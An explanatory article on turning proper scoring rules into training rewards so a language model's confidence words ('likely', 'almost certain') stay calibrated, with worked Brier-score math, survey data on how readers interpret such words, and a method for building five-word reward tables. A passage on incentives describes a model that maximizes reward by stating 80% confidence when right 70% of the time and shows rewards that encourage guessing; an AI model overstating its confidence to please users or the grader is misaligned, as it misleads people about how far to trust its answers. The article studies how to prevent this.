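# Designing training rewards that make a language model's confidence words honest

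## Confidence reports, scoring rules and what "honest by construction" means

When a language model answers a question, it can also state how likely the answer is to be right, either as a number ("80%") or a word ("likely"). Readers use this statement to decide how much to check, so it helps them only if answers marked "almost certain" are right almost every time. Current models often fall short of this. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models for their confidence and found that the most accurate model did not have the most trustworthy confidence. Several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline, despite reasonable accuracy.

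One remedy is to train the model with a reward that depends on both its stated confidence and whether its answer is correct. The designer chooses the scoring so that stating confidence truthfully yields the highest average reward. Meteorologists, test designers and statisticians worked out the mathematics behind this between 1950 and the early 1970s.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

In an early demonstration, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence report. In one version the report was a percentage. In another it was a confidence word, meaning an item from a fixed, ordered list. The list had five words running from "lowest" to "highest", each covering a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1. A model also computes a probability for each piece of text it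 generates, but these probabilities may not reflect its confidence in a claim because they apply to particular strings. As Lin and colleagues point out, a claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing, however certain the claim itself is.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

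Take a model that answers ten questions and gets six right. It marks five answers "very likely", which its developers define as 0.9, and four of those are right. It marks the other five "doubtful", defined as 0.3, and two of those are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

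ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Each confidence word is a natural group, so nobody has to choose group boundaries as they would with percentages. Here "very likely" is off by 0.1 (0.8 against 0.9) and so is "doubtful" (0.4 against 0.3), which makes the ECE 0.10.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence word in 12 pairs and the lower one in 2. In the other 10, both answers have the same word, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

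Suppose now that the model gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its average accuracy. Its calibration is perfect because six of the ten are right, but its reports are useless for telling the right answers from the wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to argue for reporting AUROC alongside ECE. The table adds a third measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

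| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.3 on five | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Judged by ECE alone, the constant report beats the first row. The Brier score puts it last, since it falls both when the numbers match the accuracy and when they spread apart for good reason. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau made the same comparison when he introduced the score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier summed over rain and no rain, so his figures are twice what the modern formula gives.)

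Constant reports also occur in practice. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The trained model got 63% right, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 each. A model with that accuracy would get the same values by claiming complete certainty every time.

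### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a stated probability according to what turned out to be true. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the rule amounts to two functions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, write them as f and g: stating confidence q earns f(q) if the answer is right and g(q) if it is wrong. If the actual chance of being right is p, the average reward for stating q is

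E(q) = p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q)

A rule is proper if, for every value of p, reporting q = p gets at least as high an average reward as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report gets a lower average reward. Strictness is needed to favor honesty, because a rule that gives every report the same reward is also proper but provides no reason to prefer the truth.

The Brier score is a penalty, so the reward is its negative: f(q) = −(1 − q)² and g(q) = −q². Substituting these into E(q) and differentiating with respect to q gives

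E′(q) = 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q)

The slope of E(q) is positive when q is below p, zero at q = p and negative above it, so the only maximum is the truthful report. E(q) expands to −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the report, so reporting q instead of p lowers E(q) by exactly (q − p)².

The logarithmic score pays f(q) = ln q and g(q) = ln(1 − q). Its average has the slope

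E′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) ÷ [q(1 − q)]

The denominator is positive between 0 and 1, so the slope again changes sign only at q = p, and the logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The two rules differ most at the ends of the scale, where the worst Brier reward is −1 but the logarithmic reward for a wrong answer stated with full certainty is −∞.

Absolute error doesn't make honest reports optimal, though it looks like an equally reasonable choice. The penalty is |1 − q| for a right answer and |0 − q| for a wrong one, so the average reward is −p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to −p + (2p − 1)q. This is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at one end. With p = 0.7 the line is −0.7 + 0.4q, and the average reward rises with stated confidence all the way up to 1. For any p below 0.5 the line slopes down and the best report is 0.

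| Report, when p = 0.7 | Average Brier reward | Average logarithmic reward | Average reward under absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 (truthful) | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | minus infinity | −0.30 |

An improper scoring rule can also reward small misstatements of confidence. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) describe a forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance but announces 65%. This raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425 under squared error, but lowers it from 0.48 to 0.47 under absolute error. It is still easy to choose an improper rule by mistake. Tan and colleagues note that a reward other researchers proposed in 2026, the negative absolute gap between a smoothed measure of accuracy and the model's confidence, is not proper.

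Forecasters who knew how the Weather Bureau would grade them could do better by "playing the system" than by studying the weather, and in 1950 Brier wanted a score that would prevent this. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) applied the idea to school tests, with scoring systems that give a student the highest expected score if and only if the student reports honest degrees of belief. Leonard Savage described the whole family of such rules in 1971. Most later work cites the version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a report that became a journal article in 2007. It made Savage's result rigorous by showing that, apart from some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when an honest reporter's average reward, plotted against p, is a strictly convex curve. For the Brier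 reward, that curve is −p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0.5 and rises towards both ends.

### From a scoring rule to a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn high rewards. The model, called the policy, generates outputs for a training question, and a program assigns each output a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more probable, and repeats this over many questions. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) states the objective as maximizing the expected reward over the training questions and the model's own sampled outputs. One common variant samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as a baseline, so that an answer becomes more probable only if its reward is above that average.

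Rewards come from two main sources. When a question has a checkable answer, as in much of mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with a reference and usually gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For other questions, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better answer from each pair, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward.

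The 1-or-0 reward is the same whatever confidence the model reports. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes that nothing in this reward discourages confident errors, and it also rewards guessing. A scoring rule corrects this by making the reward depend on the reported confidence. Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right and sometimes reports a confidence of 0.7 and sometimes 0.9. Under the Brier reward, reporting 0.7 averages −0.21 and reporting 0.9 averages −0.25, so over many questions training makes the model more likely to report 0.7.

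The main attraction of training with a proper scoring rule is that the designer needs to know only whether each answer was right, not the model's chance of being right. Lin and colleagues instead used supervised training, which needs a correct confidence label for each example, and their label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. They recognized that this could attach low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model. They called reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled and flexible, but chose supervised training because it was easier to run on OpenAI's service.

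### The promise and its conditions

A reward is "honest by construction" if, for a fixed answer and every probability p that it is right, the confidence word whose range contains p has a higher expected reward than any other word on the list. Ties are allowed only when p is exactly on the border between two ranges.

Damani and colleagues note that once the model has given its answer, the objective probability that the answer is right is either 0 or 1. A predictor is still uncertain because it has limited information and computing power. In practice, the p in this definition is the share of right answers among all the cases that look alike to the model.

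"Honest" also has a narrow meaning here, because a scoring rule compares a model's reports with outcomes, not with its internal states. Lin and colleagues instead define an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent it. Calibration is not sufficient under that definition, since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

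For the property of the reward to become a property of the trained model, four things have to hold:

- The reward is the only incentive acting on the report.
- The grader marks answers correctly.
- Training reaches the maximum of the reward.
- The model can estimate its own accuracy.

An ordinary proper scoring rule no longer guarantees a truthful forecast when the forecaster has a second incentive. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is high enough, and a forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier shows that an extra payment can cancel the forecaster's interest if the mayor knows what that interest is. If she knows it only roughly, she can limit the misreporting but generally can't eliminate it. For a language model, the second incentive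 could be people's preference for confident answers. If that preference adds 0.2q to the Brier reward, the best report moves from p to p + 0.1, so a model that is right 70% of the time maximizes its expected reward by stating 80%. Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model also affects the outcome it forecasts, because it produces the answer on which its confidence is scored.

If the grader makes mistakes, the reward trains the model to honestly predict whether its answer will be marked right, which may or may not be what a user wants to know. For example, if a grader rejects one right answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one, a model with a 90% chance of being right has an 81% chance of being marked right, so reporting 81% earns the highest expected reward.

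Only experiments can show whether training reaches the maximum, but the final improvements are probably hard to make. At p = 0.7, stating 0.75 instead of 0.70 lowers the average Brier reward by only 0.0025. The reward for a single answer stated at 0.70 is −0.09 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong, a difference 160 times as large. Tan and colleagues suggest that where optimization is difficult, or the model's capacity is limited, a designer may want a rule that deliberately favors errors in one direction.

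There is fairly encouraging evidence that models know something about which problems they can solve, even at the limit of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra with its results on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The stated probabilities were much too high, but the AUROC was 0.714, meaning the model tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve. When the ranking is usable like this, a proper reward can in principle correct the probabilities. If a model has no information about which of its answers are right, the same reward leads it to state its average accuracy every time, which is calibrated but useless, as in the ten-answer example. However, a poor AUROC before such training does not prove that the information is missing.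 When Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the correctness reward, AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model they trained on correctness alone.

Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the kinds of questions the model trained on, because the expected reward is an average over the training questions. In the same experiment, the model with the Brier term reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on six other question sets. The second figure is about half the untrained model's 0.40, so some of the calibration carried over. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their supervised method. GPT-3 learned to report confidence on addition and subtraction problems, where its median accuracy was 21%. On a new set of questions with several acceptable answers, its median accuracy was 65%, and its stated confidence was too low.

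## Choosing the confidence words and fixing what each one means

A designer first decides how many confidence words the model may use, which ones, and what range of probabilities each stands for. The borders between the ranges become the reward's thresholds, the probabilities at which the best word changes. The mathematics would work equally well with invented words, but readers already interpret words like "likely" in very different ways.

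### How people read probability words

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA, who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35, but a senior State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts this episode and argues for a fixed scale. Kent and a colleague first picked 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but they soon gave up on that version because their evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and the words couldn't convey them to a reader. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels.

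Researchers have since asked many groups of people to put numbers on such words. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and calculated averages for 35 expressions. These are spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", so people leave some room for doubt even at the ends of the scale. For 29 of the expressions, the averages differed between studies by clearly more than chance would explain. In one study, individual readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. People agree much better on the order of the words. In a comparison the paper cites, British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in a similar order but gave them considerably different numbers.

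Two recent online surveys show which words are safest. Fagen-Ulmschneider's *Perception of Probability Words* (2019) collected answers from 123 people, mainly undergraduates. Their median for "likely" was 70%, and the middle half of the answers fell between 65% and 75%. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) covered 19 phrases and had over 5,000 participants. Its median for "likely" was 75%, and the middle 80% of answers fell between 60% and 85%, according to Thimons's summary in *Tidy Tuesday* (2026). Most participants were native English speakers from Britain or the United States, and many were highly educated, so a chatbot's worldwide users probably disagree more about what these words mean.

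Almost everyone in Kucharski's data put "about even" at exactly 50%, but the middle 80% of answers for "realistic possibility" ran from 25% to 80%, and "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" were nearly as vague. "Likely" and "probable" had the same median and the same range, so readers wouldn't distinguish between them if a list used both as separate levels.

### Official scales

Kent never persuaded the agencies to adopt his scale, but several organizations now publish their own. The table compares Kent's five levels with the scales of US intelligence, UK intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and its last column gives the readings in Kucharski's data. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that the AI model Claude wrote without human direction, sets out the UK scale. The wording differs slightly between scales. For example, the IPCC's top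 term is "virtually certain", and the UK's middle term is "realistic possibility".

| Word | Kent | US | UK | IPCC | Readers: median (middle 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95–100% | 99–100% | 95% (90–99%) |
| Very or highly likely | – | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% | 90% (75–95%) |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% | 75% (60–85%) |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 40–50% | 33–66% | 50% (50–50%) |
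| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% | 20% (5–30%) |
| Very or highly unlikely | – | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% | 5% (1–20%) |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–5% | 0–1% | 2% (1–10%) |

A reward table needs ranges that meet without overlapping. The British scale has gaps, so a model with a 77% chance of being right would have no word for it. The IPCC's ranges are nested, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A designer could remove the overlap by dividing them at 66%, 90% and 99%, but "likely" would then cover a narrower range than it does in a climate report. The US scale comes closest, since its ranges meet and only the two end ranges need extending, to 0% and 100%.

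### Three ways to fix a word's meaning

The simplest approach is for the designer to choose the ranges and publish them, much as Lin and colleagues chose five equal ranges for GPT-3. This gives the thresholds directly, but readers may not follow the definitions. Fagen-Ulmschneider describes a later study of 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale but didn't use it when they read sentences containing the words. Kent had expected this kind of trouble. Some of his colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general impression, and he admitted that just as many readers were probably poets too.

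Alternatively, the designer can survey readers and fit the ranges to their answers. In Kucharski's data, the median answer is 5% for "highly unlikely", 20% for "unlikely", 50% for "about even", 75% for "likely" and 90% for "highly likely". If the model chooses among these five words and should use the one whose median is closest to its chance of being right, the thresholds lie halfway between neighboring medians, at 12.5%, 35%, 62.5% and 82.5%. "Unlikely" then covers 12.5–35%, compared with 20–45% on the US scale.

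A model that writes freely may say things like "I'm fairly sure, though I may be mixing up two events", which a survey of a few fixed words doesn't cover. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) scores such sentences with a "confidence mapper", a small language model that reads a sentence and outputs a score from 0 to 100. Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four large models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of the resulting expressions, and had five people rate each one. They then discarded ratings that were far from the average for the intended level of confidence, and tested the mapper on the 1,622 expressions that still had at least three ratings.

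The mapper's mean squared error was 51, or a typical error of about 7 points. Asking GPT-5 for a score gave a mean squared error of 183, or about 14 points. The mapper also took around a second to process a set of answers that took GPT-5 over ten minutes, which makes it practical for scoring answers during training.

These figures probably make the mapper look better than it is. The filtering removed about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, including many from people who simply read an expression differently, so the test measures agreement with the average of like-minded readers. It also contains only 64 high-confidence expressions, the ones users are most likely to act on. A fixed list of words avoids mapping errors because the program only has to look each word up, and it gives the model no chance to discover phrasings that the mapper misreads.

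Neither a published range nor a survey median shows how much readers disagree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information by treating an expression as a spread of probabilities. It uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α ÷ (α + β), is the central reading, and the sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more. Matching a Beta distribution to the averages and standard deviations in Kucharski's data gives a concentration of about 18 for "likely", 5 for "realistic possibility" and 182 for "about even".

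Yeh and colleagues use these distributions to rewrite a model's finished answers. Their system estimates the confidence that an answer conveys and corrects the mean using data on which answers were right. It then finds expressions with a similar distribution and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction. But language models, not people, judged how much confidence each listed expression conveys. The concentration in this system therefore measures how much the models agree with one another, and human readers may well disagree more.

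For a reward designer, the spread matters because it adds directly to readers' errors. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and readers understand its confidence word as probabilities with mean m and variance v. If each reader's understanding is scored as a forecast, the variance adds a third term to the average Brier score derived earlier:

p(1 − p) + (p − m)² + v

Better thresholds can reduce the second term, but only clearer words or added numbers can reduce the third. In Kucharski's data, the standard deviation for "likely" is 10.3 points, so v is about 0.011. For "realistic possibility", v is 0.042, and for "about even" it is only 0.001.

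### How models already use these words

A model already uses probability words in its own way before any reward is applied. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model had to pick one of seven likelihood words, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven words for how certain the estimate was.

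The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether stronger words went with higher probabilities, deducting points for words the model never used. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the rest scored lower. Compared with ranges from experts and the IPCC, GPT-5.4's choices were off by an average of 8 percentage points, while most other models' choices were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the event was, but GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point.

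Telling the models the central probability directly didn't improve their scores, so their weakness seems to be in turning a number into a word rather than in working out the number. When the researchers repeated the test with five likelihood words, GPT-5.4 fell to 0.79 and Qwen3-32B to 0.67, while one weak model improved from 0.18 to 0.39. The shorter list also used different words, so these results don't show that five words are harder than seven.

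The probabilities in this experiment came from outside the model, so the results don't show whether a model can judge its own answers. They suggest that a designer shouldn't assume a model already interprets the words according to the chosen scale, particularly if the model is small. Putting the ranges in the prompt is an obvious precaution. Training can then correct any remaining mismatch, because the reward defines what each word means regardless of how the model interpreted it before.

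### What a short list costs

Rounding a probability to a word loses information, and the Brier score makes it possible to calculate how much. Suppose there are n words with equally wide ranges, every value of p is equally common, and readers take each word to mean q, the middle of its range. The average penalty for rounding, (q − p)², over a range of width 1/n is then

1 ÷ (12n²)

With exact probabilities, the average Brier score in this setting would be 1/6, or about 0.167. Rounding to n words therefore worsens the score by 1 ÷ (2n²) of that value, which is 5.6% for three words, 2% for five and 1% for seven.

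Real forecasts aren't spread evenly, so these figures need checking against data. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 forecasts about world politics, which 1,832 people gave as exact percentages between 2011 and 2015. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. They repeated this for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

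| Equal categories | Added Brier score, evenly spread probabilities | Relative increase | Average increase, all forecasters | Average increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 12.5% | 31.4% | 562% |
| 3 | 0.009 | 5.6% | 11.8% | 236% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 2.0% | not tested | not tested |
| 7 | 0.002 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 40% |

Friedman and colleagues didn't test five categories. If the loss shrinks with the square of the number of categories, as in the formula, their results for three and seven both imply that five would lose around 4% for all forecasters. On that estimate, using five words instead of three recovers most of the loss, and using seven adds little more.

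The superforecasters lost far more because many of their forecasts were close to 0% or 100% and usually right. On a list of three words covering equal ranges, replacing a 99% forecast with the top word's midpoint of 83% adds 0.025 to an expected Brier score of 0.010. With seven equal ranges, the top midpoint is 93% and the increase is 0.004. On the US scale, the top midpoint is 97% and the increase is 0.0004.

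The placement of the ranges matters at least as much as their number. If every probability were equally common, the seven unequal ranges of the US scale would lose about as much as five equal ones. But on the real forecasts, the US scale lost 0.7% for all forecasters and 6% for superforecasters, while seven equal ranges lost 1.9% and 40%. A language model that gets most of its questions right resembles a superforecaster in this respect. For such a model, a five-word list should probably use two words for probabilities above 80%, even if that leaves wider ranges elsewhere.

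Precision helps only if the forecaster's probabilities are accurate enough to justify it. On the typical question, rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven categories slightly improved the scores of the whole group, although it made the superforecasters' scores worse. A coarse top category limits the damage from overconfidence, so a narrow "almost certain" range makes more sense once there is evidence from training that the model can use it properly.

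Using five equal categories adds about 0.003 to the Brier score, while readers' disagreement about what "likely" means adds about 0.011. Replacing a vague word with a clear one, or printing a number next to it, can therefore lower the score more than adding a sixth or seventh word.

### One probability in a range, or an imprecise belief

So far "likely" has stood for a single probability within a range. A model with a 70% chance of being right says "likely" because 70% lies between 55% and 80%. But a speaker might also say "likely" because the evidence supports anything from 55% to 80% and gives no reason to prefer one value over another. Statisticians represent this kind of imprecise belief as a set of probabilities.

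Proper scoring works for definite probabilities but fails for imprecise beliefs. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) consider a forecaster who may report either a single probability or a set of them. They call a scoring rule proper if, under every probability in the forecaster's set, the honest report does at least as well on average as any other report, and they prove that no such rule can be strictly proper.

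For example, suppose the actual chance is 70% and the possible reports are "70%" and "55% to 80%". For someone who believes the chance is exactly 70%, a strictly proper rule must give "70%" a higher average reward. For someone who believes only that the chance is between 55% and 80%, the rule must give "55% to 80%" at least as high an average reward as "70%" under every probability in that range, including 70%. No rule can meet both conditions, because the average reward at 70% depends only on the report.

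Giving up strictness doesn't solve the problem. The two reports must then earn the same at 70%, and likewise for every range and every probability inside it. Consider the range from 0% to 100%. The average reward for any fixed report is a straight line in p, so the average reward for honest single probabilities must follow the line for this range. But a strictly proper rule needs that average to follow a curve, because if it follows a straight line, every report earns the same. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published an earlier impossibility result in 2012. As Singh and colleagues summarize it, such rules must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts beat some imprecise ones.

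Singh and colleagues get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker combines the probabilities in the reported set, for example by taking a weighted average, and rewards the forecaster according to how well the resulting decision turns out. A forecaster who knows the exact method can earn as much reward by reporting a single well-chosen probability as by reporting the full set. So the decision-maker announces only that the weights will be drawn at random, and draws them after the report.

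Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is between 60% and 80%. The decision-maker picks a random point in the range the forecaster reports and scores that point with the Brier score. If the forecaster judges its prospects using the same random weights, it expects to do best by reporting both endpoints truthfully. Reporting only 70% would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.0033. Singh and colleagues show that this kind of rule is strictly proper when the weights can take any value.

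The solution depends on the forecaster using the decision-maker's weights when judging its own prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't include this step, because the reward depends on how often answers are right. If 70% of a certain kind of answer is right and the reward scores a random point from the reported range, the expected reward is highest when the range shrinks to exactly 70%. Training would therefore teach the model to report single probabilities. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications for future work.

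For now, a designer who wants a strictly proper reward should define each word as a range containing one probability. If users also need to know how firm that probability is, the model has to communicate this separately, and current models aren't good at it. In the experiment by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, no model scored above 0.40 on the words for certainty about an estimate. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, or 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty, compared with 0.96 for likelihood.

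### When the reader has another range in mind

If a designer adopts the US scale and training succeeds completely, the model will mark answers that are right 40% of the time as "unlikely". In Kucharski's data, however, at least half of the participants put "unlikely" at 20% or lower, and about nine in ten put it at 30% or lower. Most users would therefore dismiss these answers too readily, even though every report was honest by the official definition. Other terms could lead users to trust answers too much. Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the UK officially defines "realistic possibility" as a 40–50% chance, while the median reading in the survey was 60%.

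The reward can't detect this kind of misunderstanding because it compares the word only with the outcome, not with the reader's interpretation. Basing thresholds on surveys brings the word's defined meaning closer to the typical reader's interpretation, but can't suit two readers who interpret the word differently. Showing the range each time, as in "unlikely (20–45%)", is more promising. In experiments with the US scale, placing the numbers in brackets after the word raised the share of readings that matched the official range from about a third to two thirds. Putting the numbers in a separate table or a pop-up helped much less.

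## Building the reward table for a short list of words

A reward table has two numbers for each confidence word, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. A list of five words needs ten numbers, and if they are chosen carelessly, a word can have the highest expected reward at the wrong probabilities, or at none. Simple geometry shows which tables work and how to build one from any set of thresholds.

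### Each word covers one interval

Suppose a word earns a if the answer is right and b if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p·a + (1 − p)·b = b + (a − b)p

This is a straight line in p, running from b at p = 0 to a at p = 1. Each word has its own line, and the best word at any p is the one whose line is highest there.

If a word is best at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.6, it is also best at every value in between. Its line minus any other word's line is itself a straight line, and since that difference is at least zero at 0.3 and at 0.6, it can't be negative between them. Each word therefore covers a single unbroken interval, and the best word changes only where two lines cross.

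This rules out some meanings a designer might want. For example, no table can make "clear-cut" the best word for answers that are either almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, and "unclear" the best word for the rest, because a word that is best at both a 5% and a 95% chance of being right is also best at 50%.

In *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out when payments can encourage truthful multiple-choice answers about an uncertain event. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia state in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* that, for a single probability, such payments exist if and only if the question asks which of several intervals the probability belongs to. Their example is a university that asks admitted applicants whether their chance of enrolling is high, medium or low. The university could encourage honest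 answers by refunding part of the application fee based on the answer and whether the applicant enrolls.

### The general table

The condition also works in the designer's favor, because it means that any division of the scale into intervals has a reward table. The easiest way to build one is to treat each threshold as a bet on the answer. The bet at threshold t pays 1 − t if the answer is right and costs t if it is wrong, so its expected value is

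p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The bet is worth taking when p is above t and not when p is below t. Multiplying both amounts by a positive weight w makes the expected reward w(p − t) but doesn't change the decision.

Number the words from 0 for the lowest to n for the highest, and let t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ be the thresholds between them, with weights w₁ to wₙ. Choosing word k means taking the first k bets, so word k earns

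- if the answer is right: w₁(1 − t₁) + … + wₖ(1 − tₖ)
- if the answer is wrong: −(w₁t₁ + … + wₖtₖ)

The lowest word takes no bets and earns 0 either way.

To prove that this table is strictly proper, add up the expected values of the bets. Word k has the expected reward

w₁(p − t₁) + … + wₖ(p − tₖ)

Suppose p lies between tₖ and tₖ₊₁, so that word k is the honest choice. A higher word adds bets with thresholds above p, which all have negative expected value, while a lower word removes bets with thresholds below p, which all have positive expected value. Word k therefore has a higher expected reward than any other word. If p is exactly tₖ, the bet at that threshold has an expected value of zero, so words k − 1 and k tie for the highest expected reward.

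There are essentially no other strictly proper tables. Suppose that moving up one word raises the reward for a right answer by g and lowers the reward for a wrong answer by l. The two words must have the same expected reward at their threshold t, so t·g = (1 − t)·l. Therefore g = w(1 − t) and l = wt, where w = g + l, and w must be positive for the higher word to have the higher expected reward above t. The designer can choose only these weights and the lowest word's two rewards, each of which adds a constant to its column. The constant added to every right-answer reward acts as a correctness bonus. It doesn't move the thresholds, because the model receives it whichever word it uses.

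### A five-word example

The next table uses thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with every weight equal to 1. A right answer marked "likely" earns 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8, and a wrong one loses 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The last four columns give the average reward at different values of p.

| Word | Best range | If right | If wrong | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
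| Highly unlikely | 0–20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| About even | 40–60% | 1.4 | −0.6 | **0.40** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Likely | 60–80% | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.30 | **0.90** | **1.20** | 1.65 |
| Highly likely | 80–100% | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.80 | **1.20** | **1.80** |

At p = 0.7, "likely" has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.90. Its two neighbors each have an expected reward of 0.80, so understating or overstating by one word lowers the expected reward by 0.10. At p = 0.8, "likely" and "highly likely" have the same expected reward, as they should at the threshold between them.

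Uneven ranges need no special treatment. Fitting the same five words to Kucharski's survey gave thresholds of 12.5%, 35%, 62.5% and 82.5%. With equal weights, the rewards from the least to the most confident word are 0, 0.875, 1.525, 1.9 and 2.075 for right answers, and 0, −0.125, −0.475, −1.1 and −1.925 for wrong ones.

### Checking a table someone else has written

The same algebra gives a quick test for any existing table. For each step up the list, let g be the extra reward for a right answer and l the extra loss for a wrong one. The threshold is then

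t = l ÷ (g + l)

The weight is g + l. The table is strictly proper if all the weights are positive and the thresholds rise from one word to the next.

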